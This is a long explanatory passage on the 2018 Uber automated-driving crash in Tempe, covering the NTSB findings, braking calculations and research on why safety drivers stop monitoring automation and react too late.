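A rough calculation shows how much each rule mattered. The figures here are idealised arithmetic based on the logged speeds, and NTSB did not publish them. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 m/s, and had about 22 metres left. Suppose that it had started to brake at once. While its deceleration builds at a constant jerk *j* from a starting speed *v*, after *t* seconds

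speed = *v* − ½*jt*² and distance covered = *vt* − *jt*³/6.

With the jerk limit of 5 m/s³, deceleration takes 1.4 seconds to reach Uber's cap of 7 m/s². The car would have reached Herzberg after about 1.23 seconds, before its braking reached that cap. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, deceleration reaches the same cap in 0.35 seconds and stays there.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed on reaching Herzberg |
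|---|---|
| None beyond the planned slowdown, as happened | 39 mph |
| Immediate, under Uber's limits at the time (7 m/s², 5 m/s³) | About 35 mph |
| Immediate, with the later jerk limit (7 m/s², 20 m/s³) | About 23 mph |
| Instant full braking at 0.92 g | The car stops about five feet short |

Removing only the one-second pause would have changed little, because the jerk limit would still have kept the braking force from building up in time. Raising the jerk limit as well would have cut the impact energy by almost two-thirds. The last row uses the average deceleration that Tempe police judged the SUV could achieve on that road. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the SUV would probably still have hit her, but at low speed.

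### Volvo's emergency braking

The XC90 came from the factory with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians and cyclists, and a forward collision warning for the driver. Both worked when a person was driving but switched off automatically whenever Uber's automated driving system was on.

Volvo and Uber gave investigators two reasons. Their radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no rule for which system took priority if both issued braking commands. These were real engineering problems, but the companies had solved both by the time testing resumed that December. Uber moved its radars to another frequency, and the two companies worked out which system should take priority in which circumstances.

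Volvo simulated what its system would have done at Tempe in 20 variations of the crash, with Herzberg walking at slightly different speeds and angles. The system would have sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and applied the brakes at 1.4 seconds, before Uber's software had detected an emergency. In 17 of the 20 variations, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, with no help from the driver. In the other three, it hit her at under 10 mph.

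The simulation assumed that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed and that the sensors worked perfectly, which is optimistic for detecting a dark coat at night. Volvo was also testing its own product. The simulated results look slightly better than the system's stated abilities. The pedestrian function worked at up to 43 mph and could reduce the car's speed by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian or 30 mph for a cyclist. By those figures, a car travelling at just over 43 mph would still hit her at about 13 mph or more in the runs where she did not get clear of it.

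Two outside tests support the general result. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety organisation, drove the same model at the same speed towards a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The European safety programme Euro NCAP tested a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology and found that the car, travelling at up to 37 mph, avoided an adult crossing the road. Volvo's AEB would very likely have reduced the harm, though it is less certain that it would have prevented the collision than the 17 out of 20 result suggests. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing its function.

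### What the safety driver was doing

Uber required safety drivers to watch the road with their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake pedal, and banned phone use. NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman’s Factual Report* describes posters beside the drivers' lounge in Tempe reminding staff that phones were not allowed in the left seat.

Before she left the garage, Vasquez took a phone from her backpack and put it at the bottom of the centre console. An account in her name streamed a television show from 9:16 p.m. until just after the crash. It was "The Voice", on Hulu, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber autonomous-SUV driver streamed ‘The Voice’ just before deadly Arizona crash* (2018). Vasquez told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log shows that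 she had not touched it for 19 minutes.

The company's cabin camera recorded where she was looking, although the phone was out of its view. She looked down towards the console for nearly 11 of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, or 34% of the time. Her longest continuous glance lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the same stretch of Mill Avenue, about 23 minutes before the crash, during the car's first lap of the route.

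The NTSB counted 23 times that she looked down in about the last three minutes. Seven of these glances lasted at least three seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9. KJZZ's *Police Report Faults Back-Up Driver In Deadly Autonomous Uber Crash* (2018) reported that Tempe police separately counted more than 200 glances in 22 minutes. That is about nine a minute, close to the NTSB's rate of about eight.

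The operator last looked down about six seconds before impact, just before the radar detected Herzberg, and kept looking down for five seconds. When she looked up, about one second before impact, the software had already detected the emergency but was suppressing braking. Neither she nor the software braked before the car hit Herzberg.

Whether an attentive driver could have done better depends partly on how visible Herzberg was. In the dashcam video, she becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. Investigators who visited the road at the same time of night found that people could see much farther than the video shows. In a police test, an officer in dark clothing stood with a bicycle at the roadside edge of the median, and a colleague driving the same SUV could see her from 637 feet away. But the colleague was driving at 5 mph and knew where to look, so the test doesn't show how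 far away an ordinary driver would have noticed Herzberg.

The NTSB made a more cautious estimate. Because a driver coming round the gentle curve before the crash site might not look towards the median, it also measured from the point where the car entered the straight, 3.9 seconds before impact. It calculated that the driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of that point, and that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond.

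Even this probably understates the time available. NTSB subtracted the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the time to impact, but a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance than one at full speed. The car needed about 70 feet to stop, so braking could have begun as late as 1.1 seconds before impact. That would have given a driver about 2.8 seconds from the start of the straight to react. There is therefore a strong case that an attentive safety driver could have prevented the crash, or at least made it much less severe.

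### One driver instead of two

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two employees in each test car. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road. The other sat in the passenger seat and used a laptop to follow the planned path and record anything unusual the car did. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, after installing a tablet that made the recording simpler. Vasquez had started her training in the passenger seat and switched to the single-driver role on 25 October 2017.

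Uber told the NTSB that the change allowed it to run more test cars. Fortune (2019) reported that Cruise, by contrast, used two people in each car.

The employee in the passenger seat also kept an eye on the driver, though that was not the main purpose of the role. A colleague sitting two feet away would have seen a television show on the console, might have spotted Herzberg, and could have reported the phone. Uber relied on staff to report one another for breaking the rules, so removing the second person also removed the most likely witness. The remaining driver then had to record events on the tablet as well, which meant looking away from the road.

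The cabin camera could have replaced that witness, but Uber rarely watched the video. Managers told NTSB that they made random spot-checks, but that these were infrequent and usually followed a report that somebody had broken a rule. Uber could not produce records of when it had checked for phone use, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez before the crash. Her file contained no reprimands, and Uber had given her a bonus for her work in the last quarter of 2017.

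Uber's few video reviews between April 2017 and February 2018 identified 18 safety drivers who had broken the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although its disciplinary policy called for dismissal. Regular reviews might have found more, but even these 18 cases make it hard to treat Vasquez as a lone exception. Uber knew about most or all of them before Herzberg died.

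### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash. Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test a week later, and Uber closed its Tempe operation in May. On 20 December 2018, Uber resumed testing on a one-mile loop near its offices in Pittsburgh, after changing the car and how it was staffed.

| | At the time of the crash | From December 2018 |
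|---|---|---|
| Top testing speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |
| Volvo's AEB during automated driving | Off | On |
| Response to an emergency | One-second pause before any hard braking | No pause |
| Hard braking when a crash is unavoidable | No | Yes |
| Jerk limit | 5 m/s³ | 20 m/s³ |
| Tracking history when the label changes | Dropped | Kept |
| Pedestrians away from crosswalks | No goal | Crossing the road is a possible goal |
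| Staff in the car | One | Two |
| Longest time driving | 10 hours, with a break after 4.5 | 4 hours a shift, with a break after 2 |
| Check on the driver's attention | Occasional review of recorded video | Camera that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor |

Uber also created a separate safety department and hired people with experience in safety management. Before the crash, it had a technical system-safety team but no operational safety division or formal safety plan, and the head of operations doubled as safety manager. After the crash, the company required staff to sign its phone policy as a separate document and began carrying out the drug tests its rules already required.

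When Uber ran the crash data through its September 2018 software, the simulated car recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted that she would cross, and started braking with more than four seconds left, which prevented the crash. Uber ran this test itself, on a crash that its engineers had studied closely, so the result shows that they had fixed this failure but not how the software would handle a new one. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* notes that Uber had planned some of the software changes before the crash.

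Uber also told investigators that false alarms, the reason for the one-second pause, had not increased since it removed the pause. But the company was now driving only on a single short loop at no more than 25 mph, and a car can wait longer before braking hard at that speed. The result does not show that Uber could have removed the pause safely at 45 mph across Tempe.

### What NTSB concluded

The NTSB ruled out several explanations for the crash. It found no mechanical fault in the car and no evidence that Vasquez was tired. Neither Uber nor the police gave her a drug test, and a police specialist who examined her at the scene saw no reason for one. She had a valid licence, had completed the training and had driven this route in automated mode 73 times.

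The NTSB gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It called her long glances away from the road a typical effect of automation complacency. Critics later argued that naming her first treated Uber too leniently. The NTSB investigates to prevent further accidents, and its findings do not determine legal fault.

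The National Transportation Safety Board named three contributing failures at Uber: poor assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of safety drivers, and no adequate measures against the drivers' complacency. It attributed all three to the company's weak safety culture. It also listed two factors outside Uber. The pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, had crossed away from a crosswalk with enough methamphetamine in her blood to impair her judgement, and Arizona's transportation department had supervised the testing too loosely.

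Arizona had barely supervised Uber's testing. The state did not require Uber to apply for permission to test with a person in the car, so Uber had never submitted a safety plan. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require such an application, including a plan for dealing with inattentive safety drivers, and have experts review it. It also asked NHTSA to require companies to submit safety assessments, which were then voluntary, and to evaluate them. When the NTSB adopted its report in November 2019, other companies could still legally test in Arizona the way Uber had on the night of the crash.

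## Why people stop watching automation that mostly works

The NTSB's finding of automation complacency implies that other people in Vasquez's seat would tend to behave as she did, and Uber had caught 18 safety drivers breaking its phone rule, which suggests that some of them did. But "complacency" covers several different things that can happen to a person watching a machine. Attention can fade over time. The watcher may come to trust the machine, or may stop expecting anything to happen. Having too little to do makes some people drowsy and leads others to pick up a phone. A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for another. For example, a rest break may restore a driver's attention, but it won't reduce her trust in the software.

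### Attention fades quickly

During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but the longer they watched, the more submarines they missed. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter on the work of tank crews, describes what he and later researchers found.

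Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a simple laboratory task, the clock test. A pointer moved round a blank dial in small, regular steps, and the watcher had to report an occasional double step. Accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour, then declined more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement and have since found it in many other tasks. It is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15. In very demanding tasks it can begin within the first few minutes.

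A street is very different from a blank dial, and some of the differences make watching harder. People miss more signals when harmless events come quickly and at irregular times. If a signal could appear in several places, they concentrate on the most likely places, so they may miss a pedestrian crossing between junctions. Other differences help, because signals are easier to catch the longer they stay visible, up to about four seconds, and a pedestrian on a lit road is often in view for longer than that.

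Experiments have produced conflicting results on how well people watch several things at once. Jerison gave people three displays and found that performance declined from the first signal. Adams and his associates gave people six to 36 sources to watch for several hours and found little or no decline, although the watchers missed plenty of signals throughout. A safety driver's attention may therefore not follow Mackworth's curve, and could be patchy from the start of the shift.

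### Expecting nothing to happen

Someone can miss a signal while wide awake and looking straight at it. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people decide whether they have seen something, distinguishes two reasons for a miss. The person may have poor sensitivity, meaning they cannot tell the signal from its background, or a strict criterion, meaning they want a lot of evidence before responding.

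In vigilance experiments, false alarms usually decline over the session along with correct detections, which suggests that people become more reluctant to respond. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the drop in detections often reflects this shift, perhaps because people learn how rare the signals are. Their ability to tell signals from other events seems to fall only in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals or a rapid stream of events.

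A small example shows how much rarity alone can do. Suppose that a supervisor gives each traffic scene a mental score for how dangerous it looks. Harmless scenes score 0 on average and dangerous ones score 3, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. Write *d* for the gap of 3 between the averages, and *p* for the share of scenes that are dangerous. The supervisor will make the fewest mistakes overall by taking over whenever the score exceeds

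*d*/2 + (1/*d*) × ln[(1 − *p*)/*p*].

If the share of scenes that are dangerous falls from one in ten to one in 1,000, this threshold rises from about 2.2 to 3.8. The supervisor then catches only 21% of the dangerous scenes, down from 78%, even though their eyesight and alertness haven't changed.

A supervisor should weigh mistakes by the harm they do, rather than try to make the fewest, because missing a pedestrian can kill someone. A supervisor who counted a missed pedestrian as 1,000 times worse than a needless takeover would lower the threshold to 1.5 in the second case and catch 93%, but would also take over needlessly in about one harmless scene in 15. Because of this trade-off, a company that discourages unnecessary takeovers makes its safety drivers more likely to miss the necessary ones. Software designers face the same trade-off when they set a braking threshold.

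Real software errors can be much rarer than this. At an average of 25 mph, a car that makes one dangerous error every 10,000 miles makes one every 400 hours, or once in ten 40-hour weeks. At one error every 100,000 miles, a full-time safety driver would wait about two years for one. Laboratory experiments don't reproduce those conditions, because measuring a miss rate requires showing people a reasonable number of signals in one sitting. People detect signals more accurately and more quickly when they come more often, so laboratory results probably overstate how well supervisors detect errors.

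### Learning to trust the machine

Rarity affects anyone who watches for an unusual event, including a lookout on a ship, whereas trust concerns the machine. Supervisors who come to believe that the automation will handle whatever turns up check it less. This belief builds over days and months of good performance and persists after a night's sleep.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the founding experiment on this problem. Forty people used a desktop flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They had to keep a target on track by hand and manage the fuel while an automated routine checked for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to notice. Its reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a low or a high level, and switched between low and high every ten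 minutes for others.

After about 20 minutes, people whose automated routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. Some people in the constant group had a routine that was consistently poor, so the comparison shows that predictable automation makes people check less, not that better automation does.

Parasuraman and colleagues also tested people whose only task was to monitor the system. They caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the system's reliability varied. People in this experiment stopped checking only when they had other work to do, which suggests that they don't inevitably stop checking a machine that works. Safety drivers watch for far longer than 30 minutes and see far fewer failures, so the result does not prove that a driver with a single task would stay alert for a whole shift. But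 it strengthens the case against Uber's decision to give the driver the second employee's recording work.

In 2010, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research that followed. They concluded that complacency arises when several tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not eliminate it. A company therefore cannot assume that its safety drivers will become more watchful as they gain experience.

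### Boredom and the phone

Passive fatigue is tiredness caused by monotony and having too little to do. A driver who slept well can still grow drowsy on an empty road if the car does the steering, because she no longer makes the constant small corrections that help keep her alert. Passive fatigue differs from the vigilance decrement, which can appear in a person who is not sleepy at all. It is also hard to identify after a crash, because records of how long the driver slept and worked would look normal if monotony was the only cause.

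Turning to another task interferes with supervision most directly, because a driver looking at a phone can't see the road, however alert she is. At 44 mph, a car travels more than 300 feet during a five-second glance. In Tempe, the television show began streaming 42 minutes before the crash, so a gradual loss of attention during long monitoring doesn't fully explain why Vasquez stopped watching the road.

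These causes reinforce one another. Boredom makes a phone attractive, trust makes it seem safe to look at one, and experience then appears to confirm that it is safe. If the driver of the car that makes one dangerous error every 400 hours looks away a third of the time, regardless of what the car is doing, an error will occur while the driver is looking away only about once in 1,200 hours. On average, the driver will work full-time for 30 weeks before looking away has a visible consequence, and by then it will be a habit.

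### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic argument that all this is built into automation comes from the psychologist Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*. She was writing mainly about chemical plants and other process industries, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Her reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate the tasks that they know how to automate. They leave the operator to watch the machine and to take over when it fails.
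2. Even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens.
3. Taking over requires practised skills and an up-to-date picture of the situation. An operator who only watches loses both.
4. A takeover is usually needed because something unusual has gone wrong, so the operator then needs more skill than normal.

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge concluded that automation gives the operator a task that only someone already in control could do properly. More reliable automation makes this worse, because failures become rarer and the operator gets less practice. The most successful systems may therefore need the most spending on training for operators who rarely intervene.

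The third premise came from watching how operators worked. People who ran a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from a machine gets no such preparation. Bainbridge also knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. She thought monitoring was one of the worst kinds of job because it is very boring but carries a lot of responsibility.

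Lisanne Bainbridge doubted the obvious ways to keep operators attentive. One traditional method was to make them keep a log, but she observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also thought that deliberately making the computer fail more often would not work, because operators would stop trusting it.

Bainbridge also saw a problem with asking a person to check a computer that was installed because it decides better than people do. The operator cannot follow its calculations in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Worse, an automatic controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control, so she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. But the Uber car kept driving smoothly along its lane while it misread Herzberg for more than four seconds, so a safety driver could have known that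 something was wrong only by seeing her and noticing that the car was not slowing down.

The second premise is too strong. A 10% loss of accuracy after half an hour is serious if the signal is a pedestrian, but it does not support Bainbridge's claim that monitoring is "humanly impossible". In Parasuraman's experiment, the people who had no other task monitored very well. The third premise's point about lost skill also applies less to safety drivers than to plant operators, because most safety drivers presumably still drive their own cars and so keep their ordinary driving skills. But they rarely get to practise recognising when a car that has handled a thousand pedestrians correctly is about to mishandle one.

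The fourth premise applies well to roads, where the software is most likely to need help in situations it was not built for. Drivers also have less time to respond than plant operators, who may have several minutes to work out what is happening. Bainbridge thought that only a reliable automatic response could handle failures that develop within a few seconds. She wrote that if engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, the plant should not be built.

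### Where drivers look when the car is driving

Studies in control rooms and flight simulators are only indirect evidence about cars, but eye-tracking can measure directly whether drivers watch the road less when the car drives itself. Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, put 34 ordinary drivers in a Peugeot 308 with its engine removed, facing a 180-degree screen. The simulated Level 3 car drove through suburbs, roadworks and a motorway traffic jam, and handed control back to the driver several times. Glasses recorded the driver's gaze 50 times a second.

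Most earlier studies had let people read or use a phone while the car drove. Cai and colleagues gave their participants no other task and told them to be ready to take over. The participants looked consistently at the road when they were driving, but when the car drove, they still spent long periods looking at a tablet that displayed trip information.

Some of the time drivers spent looking at the tablet was a form of monitoring, because the tablet showed the speed limit, warned of roadworks and rated how well the car could detect its surroundings. But while they were reading it, they were not watching for pedestrians. The study may also understate how much people looked away from the road, because it counted glances at the road and at the roadside scenery together.

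An earlier study by Pipkorn and colleagues (2024), summarised by Cai and colleagues, found a larger difference. Drivers directed 75.4% of their gaze to the road when driving manually and 41.2% when the car drove. These drivers had other tasks to do, so the gap reflects both the automation and the tasks. When the car asked them to take over, the share of their gaze on the instruments temporarily rose to 40%, which left less for the road when they needed to see it.

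Both studies involved automation that lets the driver stop watching the road, so they can't show how often Level 2 drivers, who must keep watching, fail to do so. The closest evidence Cai and colleagues cite is a 2013 study by Llaneras and colleagues, in which people paid less attention to the road when several automated systems were helping them than when they had simpler assistance. That fits the idea that attention falls as the car does more of the driving, but it gives little indication of how large the effect is on an ordinary commute.

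A simulator study also can't show how drivers' trust grows over time. Participants in the Peugeot simulator spent about three hours at the university, including time for questionnaires and fitting sensors, and had 15 minutes to get used to the simulator. They also knew that nobody could be hurt. An owner who has used driver assistance every day for a year has far more evidence that it works, and may check it much less. Only studies that follow the same drivers for months in their own cars can measure that change.

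### Ordinary drivers and trained staff

None of these experiments tested safety drivers, who could be better supervisors than the people in the simulator because they are paid to watch and know that the car is a prototype. Some have also practised with staged hazards, as Uber's drivers did with motorised dummies.

Practice with frequent signals may help a good deal. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes several studies in which people who trained this way did better on a later test, even when signals had become rare. Fisk and Schneider gave people several hundred trials at a detection task, until they could do it almost without effort. Their performance then held steady for the whole session, while performance on tasks that still required deliberate effort declined. A company could have its drivers rehearse one specific event many times, such as the car failing to slow for a person ahead.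 More hours of uneventful driving would not have the same effect.

Other differences make it harder for safety drivers to stay attentive. Uber's drivers worked long shifts, often on a route they already knew well, so they had to watch for much longer than a private owner does on the way to work. Wartime radar observers, like safety drivers, had training and a strong motive, but their performance still got worse as the patrol went on.

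The 18 Uber safety drivers who broke the company's rules are the most direct evidence that safety drivers behave like everyone else, but Uber reviewed too little video to show how common the violations were. The drivers' behaviour may reflect Uber's lax enforcement as much as automation's effects on attention.

People tend to check automation less when it mostly works, and this happens in too many settings for any operator to assume that its staff are immune. How much less they check probably depends on things the operator controls, above all whether the driver has a second task.

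### Is "complacency" an explanation?

Some researchers object to the word "complacency". The psychologist Neville Moray argued that a person who misses a failure has been complacent only if they checked less often than a rational monitor would have. Nobody can watch everything all the time, so even someone who checks at the right rate will miss some failures. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, similarly argued that such terms relabel the outcome instead of explaining it. For example, an investigator may blame a missed signal on the operator's complacency and cite the missed signal as evidence of it.

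To see the force of Moray's point, suppose that an operator has other work to do and looks up *n* times an hour, at regular intervals, to check a machine. Each check costs *k* in lost time and effort. Faults occur *λ* times an hour, and each does harm at a rate of *h* an hour until the operator notices it. A fault that starts at a random moment lasts for half the interval between checks on average, or 1/(2*n*) hours. The total cost per hour is therefore

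*kn* + *λh*/(2*n*),

which is lowest when

*n* = √(*λh*/2*k*).

The best checking rate is proportional to the square root of the fault rate, so if faults become 100 times rarer, a rational operator checks a tenth as often. The table uses invented costs of *k* = 1 and *h* = 7,200.

| How often faults occur | Best interval between checks | Average time before a fault is noticed | Unnoticed fault time in 10,000 hours |
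|---|---|---|---|
| Once an hour | 1 minute | 30 seconds | 83 hours |
| Once in 100 hours | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 8.3 hours |
| Once in 10,000 hours | 100 minutes | 50 minutes | 50 minutes |

In the last row, the operator takes nearly an hour to notice a fault. An investigator who saw only that delay might well call him complacent, even though he had checked at exactly the right rate. The machine is still safer overall, but each hundredfold reduction in faults makes it only ten times safer, because the operator checks less often, which offsets part of the improvement.

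A safety driver has to watch the road almost continuously to be of much use, because an encounter with a pedestrian is over in seconds. If a software error is visible for four seconds before it is too late to act, a driver who glances up once a minute will catch about one error in 15.

The driver puts up with the tedium of checking, while most of the harm from a missed error falls on the pedestrian. By the same formula, a driver who gave that harm only a hundredth of its true weight would check a tenth as often as he should. This would be rational in a narrow sense but would still endanger people, so the employer has to set and enforce the standard for checking.

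Researchers can answer the critics by measuring checking separately from its results. They can record where people look and compare that with what the task requires, without waiting for a crash. Controlled experiments also avoid the circular reasoning, because they change one thing about the automation and test whether people catch fewer failures. Parasuraman's experiment did this, and its participants do not seem to have been perfectly rational monitors. The group whose automation had constant reliability did worse overall, even though some of its members had consistently poor automation and every reason to keep checking. This is only suggestive, since a group average can hide differences between members.

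Moray's objection is still a useful test in crash investigations. Vasquez fails it regardless of the outcome, because her job was to watch the road continuously and the cabin video shows that she did not. To call the operators in the 16 Avride crashes complacent, an investigator would need to know where they were looking and how long each error was visible before impact. Some of them may have been watching the road but had too little time to react.

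## Why an attentive supervisor can still be too late

A supervisor who sees a pedestrian in good time must still judge that the software will not avoid the pedestrian, choose between braking and steering, and move her foot or hands. The brakes then take a moment to reach full force. All of this has to happen before the last point at which braking can prevent the collision.

### The time budget

Suppose that a car travelling at speed *v* would reach a pedestrian in *T* seconds, and that its brakes can slow it at a rate *a*. At full speed, the car would cover its stopping distance in *v*/(2*a*) seconds, so the supervisor and the brakes together have

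*T* − *v*/(2*a*)

seconds before it is too late to stop.

At 45 mph, with hard braking at 7 m/s², *v*/(2*a*) is 1.4 seconds. If a pedestrian comes into view four seconds ahead, braking must therefore begin within 2.6 seconds for the car to stop in time. The table shows two ways those 2.6 seconds might be used, with invented but plausible times.

| Step | Quick judgement | Slower judgement |
|---|---|---|
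| Notice the pedestrian | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Judge that the car will not brake | 1.0 s | 1.5 s |
| Choose to brake | 0.3 s | 0.3 s |
| Move a foot to the pedal | 0.4 s | 0.4 s |
| Brakes build up force | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| Total | 2.4 s | 2.9 s |
| Result | Stops about 11 feet short | Hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph |

Both supervisors were watching the road and saw the pedestrian at the same moment. Of the steps between seeing the pedestrian and braking, judging what the car will do varies most in length, and an ordinary driver doesn't have to do it at all. Practice and a foot held over the brake can shorten some of the other steps a little.

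### Waiting to see whether the car will brake

When a pedestrian steps out in front of the car, an ordinary driver brakes, but a supervisor usually does best to leave the car alone because it is about to brake by itself. She can't be sure that the car has failed to respond until it has passed the point where it would normally have started to slow.

By then, she has already lost part of the margin. If the car normally brakes at a gentle rate *a*₁ and can brake at most at a hard rate *a*₂, the time between its usual braking point and the last possible one is

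(*v*/2) × (1/*a*₁ − 1/*a*₂).

If the car normally brakes at 3 m/s² and hard braking is 7 m/s², a supervisor at 45 mph has 1.9 seconds between the moment the car should start braking and the last moment when hard braking can still stop it before it reaches the pedestrian. At 25 mph the supervisor has only 1.1 seconds, because a slower car starts its normal stop much closer to the pedestrian. The lower speed is still safer, since if the supervisor brakes 0.3 seconds too late, the car hits the pedestrian at about 15 mph instead of 21. If the car normally brakes later and harder, at 4 m/s², the supervisor's window at 45 mph shrinks to 1.1 seconds.

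No car brakes at exactly the same point every time, which makes the judgement harder. Write *f* for the share of encounters with pedestrians in which the software fails, and *s* for the share of normal encounters in which a working car would not yet have braked. If the car hasn't braked by now, the chance that it has failed is

*f* / [*f* + (1 − *f*) × *s*].

Suppose that the software fails in one encounter in 10,000.

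| Share of normal stops that would have begun by now | Chance that the software has failed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02% |
| 90% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 1% |
| 99.99% | 50% |

A supervisor who waits to take over until the car has more likely than not failed will wait until nearly every normal stop would have begun. If hitting someone is 1,000 times as bad as a needless takeover, she should take over when the chance that the car has failed reaches about 0.1%, by which point nine in ten normal stops would have begun. She would then take over needlessly in one in ten ordinary encounters, which a company trying to collect uninterrupted test miles may not welcome. Engineers can reduce this conflict by making the car brake early and at nearly the same point each time, so that she can notice a missing response sooner.

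In *Modeling road user response timing in naturalistic traffic conflicts*, Engström, Liu and colleagues at Waymo (2024) argued that, for drivers in general, it makes little sense to time a reaction from the moment a hazard appears, because people respond once events contradict what they expected. A supervisor expects the car to cope, so she needs more contrary evidence before she reacts than a driver who knows that nobody else will brake.

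### Volvo's test-track experiments

The best-known test of this is *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018). In three experiments on a test track, 106 drivers supervised a car that steered and controlled its speed very reliably. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane to reveal either a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the automation did not respond.

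The researchers had told drivers about the system's limits and that they had to supervise it. The car's reminders to pay attention also kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Still, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. With a sample of that size, the true share could plausibly be between 19% and 39%.

Victor and colleagues concluded that these drivers had seen the object but not understood that they needed to act. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) examined when test-track drivers responded. Drivers who crashed, and drivers who trusted the car to avoid the object, reacted later than the others. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no clear difference.

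The 28% figure doesn't measure how often supervisors fail on real roads. Some drivers may have decided that a garbage bag was harmless, or that the experimenters wouldn't let them crash into anything dangerous. Half an hour of flawless driving followed by one sudden failure is also a hard test, and the participants were not trained safety drivers. But a safety driver may have seen months of flawless driving, and the study does show that a camera can record someone as fully attentive just before they fail to act.

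### What takeover times measure

Researchers have much more data on how quickly people respond when the car signals them to take over. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. The studies' average times ranged from under one second to almost 20 seconds, with an overall mean of about 2.7 seconds. People were faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already done a takeover in the experiment, and when they weren't holding a device.

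That mean is slightly longer than the total time available in the example above, even though the drivers in most of these studies had an alarm. With an alarm, a driver doesn't have to work out from the car's behaviour that she needs to take over. A safety driver whose car has failed to detect a pedestrian gets no alarm, because the software hasn't detected a problem. She may well react faster than a Level 3 driver who was reading, since she is already watching the road, but she has to judge for herself whether to take over.

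Most studies also measure only the time until the driver first brakes or steers, when she may not yet have the car under control. In a simulator study, *"Take Over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning. Those with five seconds responded sooner but handled the takeover worse. People take far longer when there is no time pressure. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton found that such drivers took between about two and 26 seconds to resume control.

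Safety drivers appear to react much faster in company records. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles: Disengagements, Accidents and Reaction Times*, used reports that companies had filed in California about times when the automation switched off or the driver took over. The average reaction time was 0.83 seconds, during which a car at 45 mph travels about 55 feet. Reaction times rose as the cars covered more miles, which the researchers attributed to growing trust. But the companies measured these times themselves, and if they started timing only once the need for a takeover was apparent, the figures leave out the time drivers spent deciding whether one was needed.

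### The Avride crashes

Avride has told regulators that its safety drivers sometimes had too little time. On 6 May 2026, NHTSA began investigating 16 crashes involving Avride's cars in Dallas and Austin, each with an operator in the driver's seat. Video the agency reviewed showed the cars changing lanes into vehicles beside them, failing to slow for vehicles ahead or entering their lane, and hitting stationary objects. NHTSA thought this might show "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence". None of the behaviours it listed involved a pedestrian.

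Avride replied that a trained operator had been on board every time, that most of its cars were moving slowly and that other road users had set off many of the crashes, Shepardson reported for Reuters. The crash reports partly support this. In five of the 16 crashes, by Avride's account, another vehicle turned or pulled out across its car's path. In others, Avride's car made the move that led to the crash. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 31101-13616* (2026), a robotaxi-tracking website's copy of an Avride federal filing, describes a car that came up behind a parked pickup and changed lanes into a van at 20 mph.

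The only reported injury is doubtful. According to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 31101-13612* (2026), an Avride car hit the open door of a parked pickup, and the other party's insurer later told Avride that someone had been hurt. Avride added the injury to its report, then removed it in May because it had received no evidence of it.

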